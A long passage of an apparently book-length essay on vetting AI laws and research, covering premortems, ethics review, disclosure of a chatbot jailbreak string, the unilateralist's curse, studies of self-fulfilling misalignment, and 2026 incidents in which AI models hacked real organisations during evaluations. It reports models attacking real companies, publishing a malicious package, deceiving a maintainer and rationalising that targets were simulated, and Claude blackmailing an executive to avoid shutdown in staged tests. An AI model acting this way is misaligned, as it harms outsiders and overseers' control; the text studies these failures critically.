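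Simulating the public is riskier. Peng and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real Americans by giving a language model detailed information about each person, then compared each twin's answers with that person's in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. The twins were also more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. A legislator who consulted simulated citizens would therefore learn least about people that ordinary consultations already tend to miss.

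### Running a premortem

Teams often keep quiet about a plan's faults because the leader likes the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein's premortem gives everybody permission to mention them. *The premortem*, a review of the method and the research on it, describes five steps:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
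4. The team members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the leader, until they have recorded them all.
5. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member pointed out that the programs would not run well on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

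In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. They did not check whether the reasons were any good. Supporters often overstate this result by saying that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30% better at identifying its causes.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic and measured their confidence in it. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, the premortem group's confidence also recovered the most. A team could therefore finish the exercise reassured by solutions that nobody has tested.

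The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the disasters that the real project's staff had missed.

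None of these experiments involved a plan that people then carried out. An AI law also differs from a torpedo because developers will try to get around it, and a team of officials may not know how they would do so. The team reviewing the audit law should therefore include at least one person who has worked on compliance at a developer. The leader should also ask for failures that the team could have prevented, because an answer such as "the government fell" doesn't help the team improve the proposal.

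### Impact statements and ethics flags

Criticism from inside a team depends on the leader's willingness to listen, but an institution can make reflection compulsory. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest said only "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed, and the share rose to 25% for theory papers. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Some authors did take the task seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

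A frank account of harms could only make a paper look worse, and authors did not know how anyone would judge their statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited and that authors wanted examples. In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility in a survey and discussions, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Its questions include whether the authors have discussed potential negative effects on society. The checklist is clearer than the statement, but easier to complete without thinking.

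Reviewers at these conferences can also flag an ethical concern. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed flagged papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. It found 446 that were later resubmitted or published elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or the removal of information that identified people.

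In 25 cases, the researchers also read the full exchanges between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version of the paper. By the time a reviewer sees a finished paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments, so a real change would take a lot of work.

The 17% may understate the effect of flags, because the study could not include people who abandoned a project after a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing. But the authors might have made some of the 76 changes without a flag.

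Nishi and colleagues recommend that ethics review begin before the research is complete, and that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. Similarly, when a sponsor reintroduces a failed bill in a legislature, the new committee should receive the old objections and the sponsor's reply to each.

### Review before funding

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to reach AI researchers earlier, while their projects were still easy to change. American universities already had review boards to protect people who take part in studies, but federal rules tell those boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the new process worked in its first year:

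1. Applicants for a grant write about a page on the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also explain how the project's design will reduce those risks.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it would like to support.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
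4. Applicants receive the comments, and some have to respond before the panel will recommend funding.
5. The programme releases the money once the process is complete. It can overrule the panel.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Stanford began requiring applicants to state what they would do about each risk.

In the first year the panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. One team was designing AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room. Another project aimed to detect stress in people at work, and an oppressive employer could abuse that technology. Its researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in all their papers. This promise is much weaker, because it does little to stop an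 employer from misusing the finished product.

In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised issues that the applicants had not written down. According to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, 58% of surveyed researchers said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). Only 23 of the 35 lead researchers responded, and some people had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review.

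The 58% at Stanford is self-reported, whereas Nishi and colleagues got the 17% at ICLR by comparing documents, so the two figures don't show that reviewing early works three times as well. When outside interviewers questioned 16 of the Stanford researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Another researcher said that the panel's comments might have made a difference if the data had not already been collected.

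The panel eventually supported all 41 projects. That could mean it improved every risky project enough, or that it was reluctant to reject colleagues' work. Outsiders could tell the difference by checking how many promises the researchers had kept two years later.

By November 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. One proposal was for a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons, and offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use. The panel wanted more, and after consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The panel then began writing a framework for preventing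 the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The main burden is on reviewers' time. Stanford HAI suggests that the US National Science Foundation add one or two people to its existing panels instead of creating a separate process. Funders would also have to change what they ask for. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

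### Working with an opponent

University colleagues may share a proposer's assumptions. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together.

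Neither the sceptics nor the worried group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the harm would come.

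The project failed to produce agreement. Knowing where the disagreement lies still helps someone checking a proposal, because they can avoid wasting months on evidence that would change nobody's mind. The method should also work better for an audit law than for human extinction, since events can settle more of the disputed questions within a year or two.

The sponsor of the audit law and a well-informed opponent could each write down how likely they think it is that developers would hide faults from auditors. They would then design a trial together, in which developers' staff try to hide planted faults, and state in advance how each possible result would change their estimates. Both people should be willing to change their position on the law in response to the results. Both should sign the final account, including the points on which they still disagree.

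### Consulting the people affected

A good opponent may still know little about how a law would affect a job applicant or a hospital. New York City held two rounds of public comments on the rules for its hiring law, Local Law 144. The final rules, published in April 2023, required audits to include the number of people left out of the calculations because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. Outsiders need that number to work out whether missing data could hide a biased result, as Gerchick and colleagues later did.

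The same version also let auditors exclude from the impact ratios any group that made up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small groups swing widely by chance, but excluding these groups means an audit can miss discrimination against them. Consultation made some parts of the text stricter and others looser, but outsiders still could not tell which employers the law covered. The city also postponed enforcement from January to July 2023.

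Companies can pay staff to respond to a consultation, while most job applicants never hear of it. Officials who want applicants' views have to find them and pay them for their time. They can use a dark logic model to list the people to approach, since each route to harm in it includes somebody who could be hurt. Officials should ask these people about their experience instead of their opinions on a draft, because "What would you do if a company's software rejected you?" is easier to answer than "Is the definition in section 5 adequate?" For each objection, officials can then publish the change they made or their reason for making none.

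### A one-page brief for the audit law

The bill would require any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to pay an independent auditor each year to check its tests for dangerous abilities, and to publish a summary. The aim is to catch dangerous faults that the developer's staff have missed or hidden.

Under the rules, the committee chair, not the sponsor, runs the review. The bill's opponents choose half of the people consulted. Reviewers have four weeks and are paid the same whatever they conclude. The chair publishes the third column of the table before anyone replies.

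| Whom to ask | What to ask | Answer that would stop the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Four compliance lawyers with experience at developers, replying anonymously | What is the cheapest way to satisfy this bill without making any model safer? | Two or more describe the same legal method, and the sponsor cannot close it |
| Five auditors of AI systems | With the access this bill gives you, how many of ten planted faults would you find? | The median is below five |
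| The agency that would enforce the law | Who would read the audits, and what could they do about a bad one? | It has no budget for such staff, or no power to act |
| Ten security managers at hospitals and banks | Which of your own checks would you drop if a model had passed this audit? | Most would drop a check that catches more faults than the audit would |
| Developers just below the threshold | Would you still train a larger model if you had to pay for this audit? | More than a third would not, and a subsidy would not change their minds |
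| The bill's best-informed opponent | What could we find out within three months that would change your mind? | They name something that would also change the sponsor's mind, and nobody has checked it |

Any answer in the third column stops the bill until the sponsor has changed the text or produced new evidence, and the person who gave the answer has seen the reply. If the sponsor still disagrees with the answer, the chair decides and publishes the reasons. Otherwise the bill goes to a vote with all the answers attached.

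## Deciding what to publish and whether to act alone

Researchers can keep a finding secret, whereas legislators have to publish a bill before anyone can vote on it. Suppose a university team discovers a short string of meaningless text that makes chatbots from four developers ignore their safeguards. If the team publishes the string, the developers can block it, but criminals can use it in the meantime.

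Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. People easily overlook these hazards, he wrote, because they are often subtler than physical dangers. Under his classification, the string would be a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, because it contains the exact details an attacker needs. The news that such strings exist would be an idea hazard, since it might lead someone to look for one. If criminals already knew about the strings but had ignored them, a press release about how well the strings work would be an attention hazard. The team can therefore publish part of what it knows and withhold the rest.

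### Choosing how much to release

| Choice | When it works best | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Attackers already have the string, or too many people need to defend themselves for the team to contact them all | Criminals use the string before developers block it |
| Tell the developers, then publish everything after a fixed delay | Developers can fix the fault in a known time | Someone else finds the string first, or developers keep asking for more time |
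| Publish how often the attack works, but not the string | Readers need to know how serious the problem is, not how to cause it | Attackers work out the missing part, while honest researchers cannot check the claim |
| Give the string only to selected laboratories or officials | A few people can solve the problem | Somebody leaks it, or the people left out are the ones who would have noticed a mistake |

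Suppose developers need two months to block the string, and criminals would take four months to find it on their own. If the team publishes at once, criminals can use the string for two months. If the team says nothing, criminals can use it after four months, until somebody notices. If the team tells the developers now and publishes in two months, criminals never get to use it. But if criminals are already using the string, waiting mainly keeps customers from protecting themselves.

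Delaying publication is much less useful when nobody can fix the fault. For example, a developer cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are public. If the team has found a cheap way to remove that model's safeguards, it has to weigh how much publishing the method would help attackers against the value of warning developers who are about to publish the weights of their next model.

OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model. The lack of visible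 misuse does not settle whether the delay was necessary, because GPT-2 may have been harmless all along, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once it had published the weights. It kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 and let customers use the model over the internet. Many leading developers now do the same, although others, such as DeepSeek, publish their weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can give a few customers access first, watch how they use the model and block uses that turn out to be dangerous. Some developers have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much of this secrecy protected the public rather than the company.

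### The case for openness

Secrecy hides errors. Suppose the university team is wrong and the string works only on outdated chatbots. Outside researchers would soon discover this, but a few selected officials might spend months preparing for a threat that does not exist. Most of the crime prevention studies in which Welsh and Rocque found harm were also hard to find.

Secrecy also makes experiments hard to repeat. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a method that developers consider promising for giving AI models good motives. They had to rely on public descriptions, and they expect that leading developers have more effective private versions. Their discouraging results therefore apply to the public version, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the private ones work better.

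People who keep a secret also gain power over everyone else. If only a developer knows how often its safeguards fail, it can tell legislators that the safeguards work well, and independent experts cannot contradict it.

These are good reasons to publish unless someone can explain who would misuse the finding, what it would let them do that they cannot already do, and why a partial release would not prevent the misuse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues reasoned this way before publishing a large collection of invented documents about AI systems behaving well and badly. They acknowledged that someone could use the same technique to make a model worse, but judged that the effect was modest and that anyone who wanted to do this had simpler methods.

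### The unilateralist's curse

One team's caution achieves little if another team publishes the same finding. Suppose 20 groups have each found the string, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is then about 64%. For N groups that each have an independent probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

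Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each group's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group will think the action is good only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

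The problem in this model is that the most optimistic group decides for everyone. No group is selfish, and the groups are as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The 64% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same expert, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay at 5%. Real research groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so the true figure is probably between the two.

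Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

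### Remedies for the curse

Under their principle of conformity, people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The obvious way to do this is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but they may not know who else has the finding, and discussing it may spread the information they want to contain.

A group that cannot talk to the others can still adjust its own estimate of the value of publishing. Before it publishes, it should ask what it would think if it knew that every other group had looked at similar evidence and decided not to. In one version of the model, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. If only one group could act, it should do so whenever its estimate is above 0. The threshold for each group rises to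 0.54 if two groups could act, and to about 1 if four could.

Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to others. Members of a group can defer to a law or an established institution, hold a vote, or act only if they believe most of the others would agree. They can still think the majority is mistaken. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

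Voting can greatly reduce the chance of a harmful release. If five groups each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one publishes is about 23% when each decides alone, but about 0.1% when a majority must agree.

The result also depends on who votes. Some groups may have avoided the research because they thought it was too dangerous, and a vote among only the groups that have the finding would leave them out. The team with the string should also ask someone who chose not to look for one.

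### When deference suppresses a warning

The same arithmetic supports the main objection to deference. Suppose publication would do good, but each of the 20 groups has only a 5% chance of recognising this. If each group acts on its own judgment, there is a 64% chance that at least one will publish. If they follow the majority, almost certainly none will.

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have made history better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, goes further by treating this as a concession that the historical record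 does not support them.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the rebels who were right and forget those who did damage. They also think past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the good and bad cases.

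Their better reply is to include more people in the vote. Many people outside the government might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. Similarly, most people who can see a developer's internal test results are its employees, who may own shares in it. If one of them finds that the company has hidden a dangerous fault, a vote among colleagues would mainly reflect the company's interests. The employee should instead consult people who understand the risk and have nothing to gain from silence.

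Separating the warning from the method also helps. An employee can report that a model gives useful advice on making weapons without repeating the advice. The case for deferring to others is much stronger for the method than for the warning, because nobody can withdraw the method once it is public.

### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

Even a warning with no dangerous details might backfire. Language models learn from internet text, which includes stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns from this text to expect such behaviour from an AI may behave that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is large, people who write about the dangers of AI are making those dangers worse.

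Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data differed in what it said about AI. Each model's basic training used about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

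The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one good and one bad action. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developer's goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and held them out to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered.

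| Text the model read | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, held-out questions | Bad choices, situations in the documents, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives the results after the researchers trained each model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

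The fall from 45% to 31% is evidence that existing text about AI makes models choose worse. It does not show that warnings caused the difference, because the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral and positive articles. Adding documents about badly behaved AI is a more direct test. This raised bad choices by only six percentage points and made no difference on the held-out questions. After the later training, the model that had read these documents made fewer bad choices than the baseline model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it.

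These reassuring results hold only when the bad examples are spread through the whole of basic training. When the researchers added them only during roughly the last tenth, bad choices on the held-out questions rose from 40% to 60%, and when they added them in a short extra stage at the end, the figure was 68%. After the later training, these models still made bad choices more often than the baseline in the situations in the documents (42% and 43%, compared with 34%), although they had read only about a tenth as many of the added documents. Developers often save high-quality text for the end of basic training, so they should check how much of it describes AI behaving badly.

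One more paper makes almost no difference on this scale. A 10,000-word paper is about 13,000 tokens, so the bad examples spread through training were equivalent to more than 400,000 papers, and the late additions to nearly 40,000. The combined effect of everything people write about dangerous AI could still matter. The experiment used small models, with one training run for each condition. Also, a model that picks the bad answer to a multiple-choice question may not act the same way when it controls a computer.

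### Later tests and what developers do

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tested documents from the same collection on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. It trained one version of the model on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through problems, but left out its usual safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

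On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, OpenAI found no consistent difference between the model trained on text about well-behaved AI and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI. The latter did better on one test of concern for people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the third model in every conversation test, perhaps because training on any text about AI behaviour made good behaviour easier to learn later. OpenAI called these results preliminary, and they concern one model.

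Anthropic is more confident that such text matters. In a staged test that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, its chatbot Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic says it has not seen such blackmail in real use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

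That headline overstates the evidence. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had covered conversations but not tasks in which Claude used tools such as email. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in its basic training, most likely from science fiction. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that good examples help, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced bad behaviour in such tests almost to zero.

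Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice's experiment, says that leading developers now use its approach, but that it is "not a one-size-fits-all solution". Baines and colleagues found one reason for caution. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about assigning ships' crews by a fair set of rules, then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the practice cases to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, it followed the rules 13% of the time. It still endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

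This experiment used an invented trading world, so it is only indirect evidence about stories of dangerous AI. It suggests that the last stages of training can easily outweigh what a model read earlier, whether that was good or bad. Developers control those stages, and they can add good examples without asking anyone to stop writing about the risks. A researcher who stays silent leaves legislators and the public less able to recognise a danger. The evidence so far does not justify withholding a warning. Someone who publishes thousands of invented examples of AI misbehaving should still label them clearly and keep them in a file that web crawlers cannot read, so that developers can easily leave them out of training.

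### A procedure for a worrying result

1. Ask a trusted colleague to repeat the experiment. A false alarm wastes other people's time and makes them less likely to believe the next warning.
2. Write down who could misuse the result, what it would let them do that they cannot do now, and who needs it to prevent harm. Include developers who might use it to build more capable models. If nobody can describe a plausible misuse, publish.
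3. Separate the warning from the method. For the string, the warning is that four chatbots fail, and how often.
4. Give the method privately to anyone who can fix the fault. If a test has already harmed outsiders, tell them too, whatever happens to the paper.
5. Estimate how long a fix will take, how many other groups may have the result, and how soon an attacker could find it. If attackers already have it, tell the people at risk how to protect themselves immediately.
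6. Before publishing the method, consult at least three people who understand the risk. One should work outside the field's usual circle, and one should have declined to do this kind of research. None should gain from publication or from silence.
7. If most of them object, withhold the method but publish the warning, unless they can explain how the warning alone would help an attacker.
8. Set a date for deciding again, such as 60 days after telling the developers. On that date, publish the method unless someone gives a specific reason to wait and says when that reason will end.

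## Running hazardous safety tests without harming outsiders

A safety test can harm outsiders before anyone has a result to publish. The main danger comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. To measure hacking ability, for example, testers hide secret information on a computer in a fictional company's network, then tell the model to break in and find it.

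Developers normally sell their models with safeguards, such as software that blocks requests for help with hacking. Testers often switch these off because they want to know what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards or stole the model. A dangerous model and a harmless one might get the same low score if the safeguards stayed on. Once they are off, the barrier between the test network and the internet is almost the only thing protecting the public. If that barrier fails, the model may attack people who never agreed to take part in the test.

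### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that some of its tests had no such barrier. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a contractor, Irregular, had built the test networks, and Anthropic's Claude models were told that they had no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

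Four of the six runs used the same exercise, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

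The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found all three cases by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's earlier reply to him suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

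The review also missed one case. In September Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked another organisation in January, during a test by the same contractor. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model took credentials, changed system settings and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic did not find the case until August. It then searched 481 million records of tests and training and found no others as serious.

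Outsiders were the first to be harmed. Anthropic later disclosed that Opus 4.7 had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report doesn't name the organisations or quantify their losses, so the public knows about the damage mainly from the company whose models caused it. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. American prosecutors, however, have wide discretion over which cases to bring.

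### Why a very rare failure still has victims

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. If every run had that chance of harming an outsider, independently of the others, the formula used above for the unilateralist's curse would give these results:

| Number of runs | Expected harmful runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 99% |

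Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that testing before a release usually takes at least thousands of simulations, often on several models. Over that many runs, a developer should expect a failure this rare to happen eventually, even though a tester who ran an exercise 1,000 times would probably see nothing wrong and might conclude that it was safe.

The runs were not really independent, since four of the six harmful ones came from one exercise. This kind of fault may cause no harm for months and then several harmful runs close together, so a period without harm is less reassuring.

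The rate also depends on which runs the developer counts. The 141,006 runs were hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. If it had divided all seven known harmful runs by the 481 million records in its later search, the rate would have been about 1 in 69 million, with the same victims. One harmful run can also have many victims, as with the package on 15 systems. A reviewer should therefore ask how many people and organisations were harmed, as well as how often harmful runs occurred.

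### Similar incidents at other organisations

OpenAI tried to seal its test environment, but its models got out and harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is a rare account by a victim. The company's staff detected the intrusion themselves and found that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. They found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that customers use.

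OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its models were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

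The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

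AISI's rate of ten in 122, or about 8%, is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable because AISI counted attempts as well as successes and gave every run internet access. A rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

Meta also reported an incident, which an Irregular spokesperson said arose from the same fault in the test environment as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI disclosed a separate case in a test by Irregular. Irregular also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*, but that doesn't show that a Google model harmed anyone. Because the disclosed incidents all involved Irregular, they are weaker evidence of carelessness at several developers than they seem. They more strongly suggest that one contractor's mistake can affect many customers.

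### Errors of set-up and choices by the model

People mistakenly left the machines online and told the models they were offline. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, found the apparent lack of live monitoring especially worrying.

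These errors explain how the models could reach outsiders, but not why they kept attacking. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but continued because it took the company to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated. The research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

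In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had changed its mind by September, after rerunning the models from points in the original tests while altering the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the environment looked more real, and stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

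Anthropic now blames two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task and were willing to risk harm to finish it. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on Claude's own account of its beliefs. This correction is more credible because a company that sells models has an incentive to blame the set-up instead.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. Even so, 30% is far too high for a tester to rely on the model's restraint. There is also no reliable way yet to check that a model will stop, whereas testers can check a network connection in an afternoon.

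### What outside reviewers have examined

The research groups METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, but Axios reported warning signs from weeks earlier. Reviewers who can see only the week of an accident will struggle to explain why nobody prevented it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. For an initial eight weeks, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. A November METR report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The analysis of the models' behaviour above is therefore Anthropic's own.

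METR also runs tests, so it has some stake in how strictly people judge testing. METR (2026) said an initial scan found no evidence that models had hacked outsiders during its own evaluations. That result is also provisional, because Anthropic's first scan missed a case.

### A procedure for hazardous tests

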